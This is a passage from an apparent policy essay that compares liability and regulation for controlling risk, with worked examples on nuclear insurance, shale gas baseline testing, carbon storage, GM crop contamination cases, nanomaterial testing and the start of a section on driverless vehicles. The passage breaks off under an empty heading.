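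The program does seem to compensate people more cheaply. Philipson and colleagues cite an estimate that, before the program, manufacturers spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient. From 1989 to 2009, the program paid patients about $2.3 billion and lawyers about $140 million, or 6 cents per dollar of compensation. The 6 cents excludes the cost of running the program and of cases that went on to court.

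### Whether liability deters useful products

The case for protection is stronger if liability discourages innovation. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, found that liability encouraged companies to invest in safer device designs but also led them to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers with different liability costs. At the average level, liability costs raised spending on research and development, relative to the size of the firm's business, by 15%. At very high levels, they lowered it. Low or moderate liability may therefore encourage firms to look for safer designs, while extreme liability makes new products too costly to pursue. But the study compared large firms in the 1980s with each other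 and did not track what happened when the law changed. Firms with dangerous products may do more research for other reasons.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) shows that very high liability reduced innovation in medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Other suppliers saw that they could face similar claims, and many stopped selling materials to implant makers. These sales were a small part of their business, so they lost little by stopping.

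Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had prompted the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. US firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This makes a general loss of demand for implants a less likely explanation. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall.

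They estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer implant failures. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered within four to five years. Implant makers remained liable for their own designs, so the exemption supports protecting suppliers who can't control the danger rather than every manufacturer that meets a standard.

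Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had more limited effects. In their paper on device litigation, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Normally, a company that faced litigation at some point had about a 37% chance each year of applying to sell a new device in the category concerned. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Competitors in the same category also introduced fewer devices. The decline didn't spread to other categories and ended soon after the litigation did, and the companies' patenting didn't slow.

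Galasso and Luo also used the *Riegel* ruling to test this. After 2008, litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over other high-risk devices. The remaining lawsuits no longer coincided with fewer new products, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing rather than design. This comparison doesn't show whether the protected devices became more dangerous.

There is some evidence that lawsuits make devices safer. Devices introduced during litigation had fewer adverse event reports, and a smaller share of the reports involved injury or death. Devices introduced after the litigation did better still. Companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. However, Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so a device might have fewer reports because fewer people used it, or a smaller share of serious ones because doctors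 avoided giving it to their sickest patients.

Litigation can also delay a safer replacement. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because patients' lawyers may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. Galasso and Luo suggest that a fixed time limit for these proceedings could bring new products to market sooner. Unlike a compliance defence, a time limit would leave patients free to sue.

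## Nuclear power, shale gas and carbon storage

Energy companies face both liability and regulation almost everywhere, but the balance between them varies considerably. Shavell's four determinants imply a different mix for nuclear power, shale gas and carbon storage, and the law only partly matches what they imply.

### Nuclear power and the shared bill

For nuclear power, three of the four determinants favour regulation. Many plants have similar equipment and hazards, so a specialist agency can study a danger once and apply the lesson everywhere. The worst accident would cost far more than any operator owns. Someone who developed cancer twenty years after an accident would struggle to prove the cause, although people who had to leave their homes could easily show why. Only administrative costs favour liability, because serious accidents are very rare.

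The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors, as the theory recommends. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which encouraged private investment by capping operators' liability to the public. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the current system. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident does more harm than that insurance covers, every owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors.

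With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers provide $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident, and the American Nuclear Society notes that they would pay in annual instalments. Congress has promised only to consider further relief if the money runs out. In 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

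Claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not reach the shared layer. Insurers had $140 million available in the first layer and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last of these came from a case that ended in 2003.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Suppose the worst accident at a reactor would do $200 billion of harm and has a 1-in-100,000 chance in any year. The scheme would leave about $184 billion unpaid, so the industry avoids an expected cost of $1.8 million a year for each reactor. That is more than the average site pays for its insurance. If the chance were one in a million, the figure would be $184,000. A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even the higher figure comes to about 0.02 cents per kilowatt-hour.

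The liability cap is therefore a subsidy compared with a rule that made the industry pay for all the harm it caused. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a disaster, which no one can estimate well because such disasters are so rare.

Repealing the cap would leave most of this subsidy in place, because an owner with $10 billion of assets couldn't pay $200 billion under any rule. Its victims would also collect less than the scheme now provides. The owner may pay more under the Act than without it. Without the Act, the accident would cost this owner an expected $100,000 a year. Under the Act, if all 95 reactors were equally risky, the owner of one would expect to pay about $158,000 a year towards accidents at any of them, on top of its insurance premium.

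More seriously, the Act weakens the incentive to take care. An owner whose reactor fails pays the same amount per reactor as an owner on the other side of the country. If the owner in the example halved the risk at its plant, it would save $50,000 a year in expected damages without the Act, but only about $830 in shared payments with it. Its insurer might also reduce the premium. The prospect of losing a valuable reactor is still a strong reason to be careful, but that loss is no larger if a city lies downwind.

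Sharing the cost of an accident could in principle make reactor owners monitor one another, but the same arithmetic suggests that this effect is weak. Halving the risk at one reactor would save the owners of the other 94 a combined $78,000 or so a year, which would not pay for much inspection. A company with twenty reactors has more reason to monitor the others, since an accident at any reactor could cost it $3.3 billion.

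US operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But they founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, when the shared payments had been law for about four years. They also had another reason to worry about the least safe operator, because an accident at one plant can lead to new rules for all. After Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC required every licensee to insure against the cost of cleaning up its own site. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion.

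The theory supports strict licensing, and a shared fund is a reasonable way to compensate victims. But the theory gives no reason to charge careful and careless owners the same amount. An annual charge that rose with each plant's risk would restore some of the incentive to take care, without requiring any owner to have $200 billion. The NRC would have to estimate each plant's risk, which is difficult, but it must already study much of the same evidence to license the plant.

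Applying for a licence has become cheaper for developers of advanced reactors. Since October 2025, when the fee provisions of the ADVANCE Act of 2024 took effect, the NRC has charged them less for some of its work. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reports that a rule completed in June 2026 set the reduced rate at $154 an hour, compared with the usual $337, and lets applicants know their maximum fees in advance. Lower fees help new firms enter the industry, but they don't change who would pay for an accident.

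The same rule gives the NRC's budget for the 2026 financial year as $971.5 million, or about $10 million for each reactor in the insurance scheme, although the agency also regulates other nuclear facilities and materials. In the example, spending $10 million a year on a reactor would be worthwhile if it cut the annual chance of the accident from 6 in 100,000 or more to 1 in 100,000. The reduction would have to be larger to cover the operator's compliance costs as well.

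### Shale gas and two ways to divide the work

Companies extract gas from shale by fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid, a method often called fracking. Neighbours worry most about their groundwater. In *The Shale Oil and Gas Revolution, Hydraulic Fracturing, and Water Contamination* (2015), abridged from a 2013 article, Merrill and Schizer saw little evidence that fracturing contaminates groundwater directly, since it usually takes place thousands of feet below the water table. They thought surface spills, badly handled waste and gas leaking into water wells might matter more.

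Whether the regulator or the driller knows more depends on the hazard. Blowouts, leaking well pipes and waste disposal are familiar from ordinary drilling, so a regulator can write one rule for every site. Whether gas or fluid will escape through the rock depends on local geology, which the driller knows better. The driller's better knowledge favours liability, but landowners may not be able to show which company contaminated their water, or whether any company did. Some drillers are also too small to pay damages, as the response to Texas's bond requirement suggests.

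In *Managing the Risks of Shale Gas Development*, Olmstead and Richardson (2014) apply Shavell's determinants and would start by improving liability. They suggest shifting the burden of proof towards drillers, requiring larger bonds and making companies disclose more. Where regulation is necessary, they recommend considering market-based tools, such as a tax on extracted gas that reflects the harm it does to others.

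They think the current division of labour between liability and regulation is broadly right. A summary of the same title from the research institute Resources for the Future calls liability "probably the more important driver" of drillers' precautions. This is a judgement, and they acknowledge that evidence is needed on how well the current system works. Abelkop (2014) notes in *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument* that such evidence is scarce for environmental lawsuits in general.

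Merrill and Schizer give regulation the larger role. They would have state regulators require the best available practices for familiar hazards, and they propose three accompanying liability rules. A driller that breaks a regulation would pay for any contamination that results. A driller that complies would generally have a defence against claims that it should have done more. If no regulation covers the cause, or nobody can tell how the contamination happened, the court would presume negligence unless the driller proved otherwise.

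This compliance defence covers only what the regulator has examined, so it avoids one of Shavell's objections. But it still gives drillers no reason to take more care than the standard requires, even when they drill beside a town's only source of water.

Merrill and Schizer expect the defence to make companies support protective regulations. But companies may prefer a lax regulation, which would give them the same defence at lower cost, so the defence is safest where the regulator is hard to capture. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Merrill and Schizer don't discuss how interest groups influence regulation, although oil and gas companies deal repeatedly with the same state regulators.

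### Making drillers test the water first

Both proposals would make it easier to prove who contaminated a well. Merrill and Schizer consider the most important step to be baseline testing, the testing of groundwater before drilling begins. Drillers have little reason to do this under ordinary liability, but a presumption that they caused any contamination can give them one.

Suppose a driller works near eleven water wells. Natural methane has already spoiled one of them, though nobody knows it. Drilling has a 1% chance of spoiling each of the other ten, and a spoiled well costs its owner $50,000, so the expected harm is $5,000. If owners can prove the cause in only one in five cases where drilling spoiled the well, the driller expects to pay $1,000. Testing the water before drilling would help owners prove the other cases and raise the expected payment to $5,000, so the driller is better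 off not testing.

Now suppose the law presumes that the driller caused any contamination nearby. Without tests, the driller expects to pay $55,000, because it must also pay for the well that was already contaminated. Tests at $500 a well would cost $5,500 in total and defeat the claim for that well, leaving only $5,000 in expected damages for harm the driller causes. The driller therefore tests, and its expected damages equal the harm it is expected to cause.

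West Virginia has a presumption of this kind for water supplies within 1,000 feet of an oil or gas well, according to the law firm Spilman Thomas & Battle. The driller can rebut it with evidence. Segarnick (2016) explains in *Pre-Drilling Groundwater Quality Testing and the Rebuttable Presumption of Liability* that some states require baseline tests directly, others rely on a presumption, and some use both. A report from Harvard Law School (2019) recommends both. Using both makes sense where some drillers have few assets, because the threat of damages may not persuade them to test, but a direct requirement still binds them.

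Landowners may refuse a test to protect their privacy, or because they would have to disclose a bad result when they sold the property. If a landowner refuses, Merrill and Schizer would presume that drilling did not cause the contamination and require the landowner to prove that it did.

A baseline test shows only that the water changed after drilling began. To identify the source, Merrill and Schizer also propose that each company add its own harmless tracer chemical to its fracturing fluid. The tracers would help when several companies drill in the same area, but they wouldn't identify the source of methane that escaped without the fluid.

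If many drillers proved unable to pay, Merrill and Schizer would create an insurance fund that, unlike the nuclear scheme, charged higher fees to companies that had more accidents. A bond would work better for a company that drilled a few wells and then closed, because the fund would have little record on which to base that company's fee.

The law already broadly resembles both proposals. State commissions regulate how companies build wells, and ordinary liability covers much of the rest. The law differs most from the theory in places where nobody has to test the water and landowners must still prove the cause.

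### Carbon storage and harm that arrives late

Companies can keep carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by injecting it into porous rock, typically 3,000 to 10,000 feet down, where it should stay for around a thousand years. The gas may leak, or the pressure may push salty water up into drinking-water aquifers. Adelman and Duncan (2011), in *The Limits of Liability in Promoting Safe Geologic Sequestration of CO2*, regard the salty water as the greater danger. The gas may spread several kilometres from the well, while the raised pressure may extend for tens of kilometres.

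Adelman and Duncan apply Shavell's determinants to carbon storage and find fewer obstacles to liability than many critics do. Storage sites are large and expensive, so they expect the owners to be companies big enough to pay for the fairly modest harm a leak would do. Only two substances can escape, and companies must record how much gas they inject, so the cause of any harm should be easier to establish than at an old chemical dump.

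The main obstacle to relying on liability for carbon storage is delay. Models suggest that salty water could escape within a decade, but gas might leak for many decades after injection. Adelman and Duncan calculate that, at a discount rate of 2% a year, $1 million of liability due in 40 years is equivalent to about $453,000 today.

Discounting weakens a company's incentives only if the company discounts future harm more heavily than society does. At a 7% discount rate, the same liability counts for only about $67,000. If 2% is the right rate for society, the company has about 15% of the incentive it should have, as if it had a 15% chance of being sued. For a leak after ten years, the figure is about 62%. Managers may give late leaks even less weight, since they often look only 10 to 15 years ahead.

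Adelman and Duncan conclude that long-term liability deters so little that governments can take it over without making companies less careful. Safety therefore depends mainly on regulation, especially of where companies store the carbon dioxide. For earlier leaks, they would use liability to encourage companies to pick better sites. A federal agency would rank sites by features such as depth, the quality of the rock above and the number of old wells nearby. Companies at lower-ranked sites would face strict liability, while those at better sites would mostly face a negligence rule.

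The Environmental Defense Fund disagrees about long-term liability. In *States should not weaken liability laws for CCS projects*, it calls liability for failures "a strong motivator" for owners and operators. The figures above partly support this, since liability still provides 15% of the proper incentive, but at that level it can't be the main protection against late leaks. Eames and Anderson (2013), in *The Layered Approach to Liability for Geologic Sequestration of CO2*, reply to Adelman and Duncan that the industry needs favourable economics within normal liability, not new liability rules.

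Adelman and Duncan may also be too confident that companies could pay. They doubt that companies would move storage into small subsidiaries, because large sites are cheaper to run. But oil tankers are also large investments, and shipping companies still put each ship in its own company. Companies have even more reason to do this with a storage site once injection ends, because the site stops earning money but can still cause harm.

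### Who is responsible for a closed site

In the United States, a company needs a Class VI permit to inject carbon dioxide underground for storage. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues these permits unless it has handed the task to a state. The rules require companies to model where the gas will go, monitor it continuously and, by default, look after the site for 50 years after injection ends, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *Texas Takes the Reins on Class VI Carbon Sequestration Wells*.

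When the regulator is satisfied after this period, it approves the site's closure. The Great Plains Institute and Environmental Defense Fund's *Approaches to Long-Term Liability of Class VI Injection Wells* (2024) explains that the company then stops routine monitoring and gets back the money or guarantees it provided as financial security. It can still be sued until the legal time limits expire, and the regulator can order it to act if a leak seriously threatens drinking water. The federal rule therefore keeps the company liable but releases the security backing that liability, at a time when the company may be about to dissolve.

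Some states instead take over liability when a site closes. Environmental groups challenged the EPA's decisions to let Louisiana and West Virginia issue permits, partly because they thought these transfers made state rules weaker than federal ones. The EPA and the states replied that the liability moves to a state fund rather than disappearing, according to Haynes Boone's *Texas Is One Step Closer to Primacy for Carbon Injection Well Permits*.

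Neither case has settled the question. A federal appeals court dismissed the Louisiana challenge because the groups had no standing to sue. Arnold & Porter's *CCUS State Update 2026* (2026) reports that the West Virginia case still had no hearing date in May 2026.

California requires much longer protection. A 2022 state law calls for financial security for at least 100 years after injection. In May 2026 the state's regulator proposed 100 years of monitoring. Under the proposal, a company might shorten that period by showing, after at least ten years, that the gas had stabilised.

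If a state insists on taking over liability, the Great Plains Institute and the Environmental Defense Fund propose four exceptions. The company would become responsible again if it had broken the rules before closure, if it had given the regulator seriously misleading information, if a leak for which it was responsible endangered drinking water, or if the state's fund couldn't cover the costs. The first two preserve an incentive to operate the site properly and report honestly, but they work only if the company still exists.

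The European Union's *Directive 2009/31/EC* (2009) also eventually transfers responsibility for stored carbon dioxide to the state. A company must provide financial security before it injects the gas, and the authorities adjust the amount as their estimates of the risk and costs change. The state takes over when all the available evidence indicates permanent containment, normally at least 20 years after injection ends. Before then, the company must contribute enough to cover at least 30 years of expected monitoring. Afterwards, the state can recover further costs only if the company was at fault, for example if it was negligent or concealed information.

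This system fits the theory better than the US federal rule does, because the state receives money along with the responsibility. But the required minimum covers only monitoring, so taxpayers could still have to pay for a serious leak. In 2024 the European Commission revised its guidance to take a more risk-based approach to the money companies must set aside, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is revising several policy documents*.

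The directive also covers harm that nobody would sue over. Leaked carbon dioxide contributes to climate change, but each victim's loss is tiny. Until the transfer, a company must therefore surrender emission allowances for any gas that escapes. If 100,000 tonnes leaked and allowances cost €70 a tonne, the company would have to surrender allowances worth €7 million, without anyone having to prove damage.

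### The three technologies compared

| Determinant | Nuclear power | Shale gas | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The regulator knows a great deal about hazards that plants share | Drillers know local geology; regulators know the familiar hazards | Companies know their own sites; nobody has long experience of leaks |
| Could injurers pay? | Not for the worst accident | Large drillers usually could; small ones might not | Probably during injection; perhaps not decades later |
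| Would anyone sue? | Yes for evacuation and lost property; later cancers are hard to trace | Often not successfully without a baseline test | Probably for early leaks into drinking water; not for climate harm |
| Which tool costs less to run? | Liability, because serious accidents are rare | Regulation for common hazards; liability for isolated ones | Liability for early leaks, if claims are few and simple; monitoring may last a century |
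| What the answers favour | Strict licensing, with charges that reflect each plant's risk | Standards for familiar hazards; liability with baseline tests for the rest | Standards for choosing sites and secured funds for late leaks; liability for early ones |

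## Genetically modified crops and nanomaterials

A company that modifies a crop knows which gene it inserted, and a company that makes nanomaterials, which are engineered at a scale below about 100 nanometres, knows what its particles consist of. But neither they nor their regulators know much about what the products will do once they spread. Whether liability works therefore depends mainly on the kind of harm. A farmer who loses export sales because of a stray gene can usually show the cause. Liability works less well if the gene reaches wild plants, because they have no owner who could sue, or if someone falls ill, because they may never suspect a sunscreen containing nanomaterials that they used twenty years earlier.

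### StarLink maize and LibertyLink rice

Aventis CropScience modified StarLink maize to resist insects. In 1998 the EPA approved it for animal feed but not for human food, because a protein in it might cause allergies. Growers had to keep it apart from other maize. In September 2000 traces turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of food products. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no evidence of allergic reactions, according to the magazine Reason. Consumers settled their claims for $9 million, mostly in discount coupons.

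Farmers who had never planted StarLink maize lost more. Natural Products Insider's *Aventis Signs Settlement with Farmers* (2001) reports that Aventis agreed with 17 states to pay 25 cents for each bushel of contaminated maize, including ordinary maize grown within 660 feet of StarLink. Other farmers sued because the scandal had lowered the price of all American maize. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, but in July 2002 a federal court let the farmers pursue a public nuisance claim, and the case later settled for $110 million.

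Under the settlement described in SeedQuest's *Settlement proposed in non-StarLink corn farmer class action litigations*, farmers whose own crops or equipment had been contaminated could share at most $10 million. The settlement also compensated farmers for the general fall in corn prices. According to Third World Network, a campaign group, about 8,000 of an estimated 25,000 eligible farmers in Nebraska filed claims, and they received an average of about $1,235. Hardly anyone would have hired a lawyer for that amount, so compensation depended on a group lawsuit.

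LibertyLink rice, which resists a herbicide, had no approval for sale. Aventis had grown it only in field trials, which ended in 2001, and Bayer bought the company the following year. In August 2006 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it had found traces of it in the country's long-grain rice. Several importing countries banned American rice, and rice futures fell by nearly 14%.

More than 11,000 farmers, mills, exporters and others sued Bayer. World Grain reports that the judge refused to allow a class action in 2008 and instead held bellwether trials, in which a few farmers' cases are tried to help estimate the value of the rest. Farmers won six jury verdicts before Bayer agreed to pay $750 million, according to Claims Journal (2011). Farm Progress notes that this came on top of earlier settlements with some of the plaintiffs. Bayer continued to deny negligence, DW (2011) reported.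 The Department of Agriculture had closed its investigation in 2007 without taking enforcement action against the company.

### What the two cases say about liability

The plaintiffs could prove their losses because laboratories can detect an inserted gene, and each gene came from one developer. Aventis and Bayer could also afford to pay. *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*, an article in the University of Illinois's farmdoc daily, concludes that courts will hold developers responsible for market losses when unauthorised crops mix with conventional ones.

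Liability was still needed after approval in both cases. The farmers' case over StarLink relied on Aventis's breach of several duties in its EPA permit. But the permit was also badly suited to the crop, because it allowed no trace of StarLink in food, while keeping the maize separate depended on thousands of farmers and grain stores that neither the EPA nor Aventis could watch closely. Don Hutchens of the Nebraska Corn Board, quoted by Third World Network, blamed the EPA for approving the maize on those terms.

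Regulatory approval may not protect a developer from being sued. Syngenta sold a modified maize in the United States with all the necessary American approvals, but China had not yet approved it and began rejecting shipments in 2013. American farmers sued over the fall in prices, and Syngenta settled for $1.51 billion. American regulators had examined whether the maize was safe, but not whether selling it before China approved it would close an export market. The case fits Shavell's argument that compliance should protect a firm only for what the regulator reviewed.

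These settlements may exceed what the mistakes cost society, because a fall in prices is partly a transfer. If a farmer sells rice for $86,000 instead of $100,000, the farmer loses $14,000, but the buyer saves the same amount. The cost to society comes from testing grain, cleaning equipment, discarding food and losing buyers who would have valued the crop more. Price changes also have several causes. Most of the fall in maize exports to Japan and South Korea after the StarLink scandal had other causes, including large harvests in Argentina and Brazil.

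If developers expect to pay for every fall in prices, they may spend too much on keeping crops apart. Compensating the farmers may still be fair. The StarLink and LibertyLink cases don't show whether large settlements make developers more careful. The LibertyLink case came after the StarLink scandal, but its test plantings had ended before Aventis settled the maize growers' lawsuit.

### Approval in the United States and the European Union

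US agencies review genetically modified crops under laws mostly written before such crops existed. The Department of Agriculture considers whether a crop could harm other plants, the EPA reviews crops that produce their own pesticide, and the FDA consults developers about food safety. Neighbours who suffer losses from an approved crop have to rely on ordinary lawsuits.

The European Union has required more before a crop reaches the market. A developer must have each genetically modified plant assessed for risk and authorised, and must then label it, keep it traceable and usually monitor its environmental effects. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that these rules also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

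The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) relaxes the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms for plants that contain no genes from species they couldn't be crossed with. A plant belongs to category 1 if conventional breeding or nature could have produced it, which officials judge by limits on the number and size of the changes to its DNA. Category 1 plants are exempt from the rules. Other edited plants go into category 2 and still need authorisation, as do any plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the change.

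The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Edited plants remain subject to the old rules until then. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed requirements for checking category 1 status.

An authority will have 30 working days to report whether a plant meets the category 1 criteria. Under the regulation, this check involves no risk assessment. The check resembles sorting injurers by the size of their factories in Shavell's model, since the number of edits is easy to verify but may be only loosely related to what a plant does in a field. Excluding herbicide-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants from category 1 removes two of the more obvious cases where the number of edits is a poor guide.

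The change also affects liability, because laboratories can't always distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence. Tests might therefore fail to detect another case of contamination like StarLink. The regulation partly replaces testing with records. The Commission must keep a public database of category 1 plants, and seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number. A farmer could use these records to show which seed a neighbour bought, but would still struggle to show that it had mixed with the farmer's own harvest.

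Farmers may also have fewer grounds to sue. Organic growers can't use category 1 plants, but accidental traces in their crops won't break the organic rules. Buyers could still refuse those crops.

Those liable may also become less able to pay. Gene editing is relatively quick and easy, and EU lawmakers want small breeders to use it. A small breeder could not pay $750 million, just as a small driller could not pay for a ruined aquifer.

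### Ecological harm without an owner

Suppose a developer could leave more space around its test fields for $3 million, which would reduce expected losses to other farmers by $5 million and expected harm to wild plants by $2 million. Liability to the farmers is enough to make the developer leave the space. Now suppose surveying nearby wild plants for the new gene would cost $1 million and prevent $2 million of harm, all of it to the wild plants. The developer has no reason to pay for the survey, because nobody would sue over that harm.

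The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 lets a public authority act when the damaged resource has no owner. A company that releases genetically modified organisms must prevent or repair significant damage to protected species and habitats, water or land, even if it was not at fault. The authority bases the company's bill on the cost of restoration, so courts don't have to set a monetary value on wild species. The directive leaves farmers' lost sales to national law.

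The directive has several gaps. Member states may excuse a company that was not at fault if its permit expressly allowed the release, or if scientific knowledge at the time did not suggest that the release was likely to cause damage. For a new crop, those exceptions could cover most of the harm that matters. The directive also doesn't require companies to carry insurance. If a gene has spread through a wild population, it may be impossible to remove, and authorities can then require the company to restore habitat elsewhere.

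The new regulation probably narrows the directive further. Category 1 plants remain subject to environmental liability, as conventional plants are. But the directive makes companies strictly liable only for listed dangerous activities, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. If category 1 plants no longer count as such organisms, growers and developers would normally be liable only if they were at fault, and only for damage to protected species and habitats.

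The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, a treaty in force since 2018, takes a similar approach to modified organisms that have crossed a border. Member countries must require whoever controls the organism to respond to significant damage to biodiversity. If that party does nothing, the authorities may act and recover the cost. Each member country may decide whether to demand insurance or other financial security, and how to deal with private losses. The United States, a major exporter of modified crops, has not joined.

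### Why testing a nanomaterial can increase liability

Manufacturers add nanomaterials to products such as sunscreens, wrinkle creams and coatings because very small particles behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. The small particles may also be able to pass through barriers in the body. Loose particles cause more concern than particles fixed in a solid, such as the frame of a tennis racket.

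Liability works poorly for harm from nanoparticles. Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, points out that few customers know which creams contain nanoparticles, and almost nobody keeps a record of the creams they have used. Any illness might appear decades later and have other possible causes. There is no reason to expect nanoparticles to cause a distinctive disease, as asbestos did. IndustryWeek's *Could Nanotechnology Face Mass Torts?* adds that exposure varies so much between products that lawyers would have to start again with almost every case.

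Shavell's preservative maker tested its product before selling it. Dana considers a company that is already selling a cream and must decide whether to test it. If the test reveals harm, the company withdraws the cream and has to compensate earlier customers. If it doesn't test, it keeps selling the cream for as long as it planned and pays only if outside researchers later discover the harm.

Dana's conditions simplify to a single inequality. The company tests only if

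R < t(qL₂ − L₁)

Here R is the cost of the test and t is the chance that it reveals harm. L₁ is the company's liability to people who bought the cream before the result, L₂ is its liability if it sells the cream for the full period, and q is the chance that outsiders eventually trace the harm. If qL₂ is less than L₁, the company has no financial reason to run the test, even if it is free.

In Dana's example, L₁ is $3 million, L₂ is $400 million and q is 0.7%. The company expects to pay $2.8 million if it stays ignorant and $3 million if a free, reliable test reveals the harm. It therefore saves $200,000 by not testing, although testing could prevent nearly $400 million of harm.

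The company could have reason to avoid the test even if the chance of discovery were higher. The example assumes that the test result arrives when less than 1% of the potential liability has built up. If a quarter had built up by then, L₁ would be $100 million, and the company would avoid the test unless outsiders had more than a 25% chance of tracing the harm.

Dana proposes protecting companies from some claims if they test. Without liability to earlier customers, the company in the example would be willing to pay up to $2.8 million for a reliable test. But protection for testing after launch could tempt companies to skip the pre-launch tests that can prevent anyone from being harmed. Dana would therefore require testing both before and after launch. Companies would have to publish their results under government supervision, and they would remain liable if they ignored a known danger.

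Dana would require all companies to carry liability insurance so that victims aren't left with nothing, with subsidies for companies that test. Rakhlin's *Regulating Nanotechnology* (2008) also proposes compulsory insurance, provided jointly by private insurers and the government. Insurance would help small producers pay damages, but insurers couldn't base premiums on danger until someone had measured it.

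A legal duty to test could produce the same information without taking away anyone's right to sue. Dana accepts a role for compulsory tests but doubts that regulators can keep up with new products, since companies know more about what they are about to sell. This gap in knowledge is a good reason to offer an incentive alongside compulsory tests, but a weaker reason to rely on the incentive alone.

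### What regulators asked for

In the 2000s, the EPA could hardly order safety tests because it first needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, and without tests it often had none. Only about 15% of companies' notices for new chemicals included health or safety data. Companies could also claim an exemption for chemicals made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year, which would have covered most nanomaterials.

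In 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests. In 2017, the agency required makers of many nanomaterials to file a one-time report of what they already knew about quantities, uses, exposure and health effects. It did not require them to run new tests.

Since 2020 the EU's chemicals law, REACH, has explicitly required companies to describe the nanoscale forms of each substance they register and provide safety information on them. This puts the cost of producing evidence on the companies. But they need to register a substance only if they make or import at least a tonne of it a year, so ten small firms making 900 kilograms each could put nine tonnes a year on the market without registering any of it.

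France has a much lower threshold. Since 2013, companies there have had to declare nanomaterials each year if they handle as little as 100 grams. The EU also requires cosmetics labels to mark nanomaterial ingredients with the word "nano", which makes it easier for customers to find out what they used.

In October 2019, an American Bar Association article found that the predicted wave of large nanotechnology liability cases had not arrived. The products may be safe, but the lack of claims is weak evidence of that, because any slow disease would have had little time to appear and victims would find it hard to identify the cause.

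### When information matters more than a standard of care

Liability can work for lost crop sales even if the regulator knows little. When harm is slow or widely spread, a regulator may do more good by requiring information than by requiring a particular precaution.

Suppose companies want to sell 100 new nanomaterials, each worth $4 million before counting any harm. Ten are toxic and would do $50 million of harm each, but nobody knows which. Sealing the particles in resin costs $3 million per material and prevents four-fifths of the harm. A laboratory screen costs $500,000 and identifies eight of the ten toxic materials, but wrongly fails five safe ones. The table gives totals in millions of dollars.

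| Policy | Value of materials sold | Cost of sealing or screening | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 400 | 0 | 500 | −100 |
| Require sealing of all | 400 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Ban all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen all and ban those that fail | 348 | 50 | 100 | 198 |

Sealing every material wastes money on the 90 that are safe, while screening shows which ones need sealing. If victims could trace the harm only one time in a hundred, companies wouldn't pay for the screen voluntarily, because each would expect to pay $50,000 in damages, a tenth of the cost of the screen.

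The screen must identify at least four of the ten toxic materials to do better than a ban. Quick laboratory tests may miss harm that takes decades to develop, so companies would also have to monitor materials after they went on sale.

A useful record for crops could be much cheaper. EU countries already have to register where farmers grow authorised genetically modified crops, but that duty will not cover Category 1 plants once they stop counting as genetically modified. Seed labels will still show what a farmer bought. If a wild plant declines ten years later, though, researchers will also need to know which fields the edited crop grew in.

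## Driverless vehicles and software security

A company can change the software in a car or phone overnight. A regulator that approved last month's version may know little about today's, while the maker has the code, the test results and often a record of every failure. This gap in knowledge favours liability over safety regulation for both driverless vehicles and software. But liability works only if makers expect to pay for the harm they cause, and they are much more likely to have to pay after a car crash than after a computer attack.

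### Why crashes suit liability

Crash victims know immediately that they have been harmed, and the vehicle's records can help show why. Most crashes do little damage compared with a large carmaker's assets. Crashes are also common enough that if a software update makes cars less safe, the carmaker may see its damages bill rise within months. A company that stores carbon dioxide underground might wait decades for a similar sign that something is wrong.

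The case for a standard is stronger where many vehicles could fail at once. A start-up with $50 million could pay for 1,000 crashes that each did $50,000 of harm, which might be as many as its vehicles would have in years of ordinary driving. If a faulty update made 10,000 of its vehicles crash on one day, the harm would be $500 million and the company could pay only a tenth of it.

A regulator could require the company to try each update on 1% of its vehicles first. If the trial revealed the fault in time, the fault would cause about 100 crashes and $5 million of harm, which the company could pay for. The regulator wouldn't have to understand the update, so this rule would go out of date more slowly than a list of approved sensors. The rule wouldn't stop a hacker who took control of the whole fleet, so the regulator might also set a standard for protection against attack.

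### Paying damages to the state

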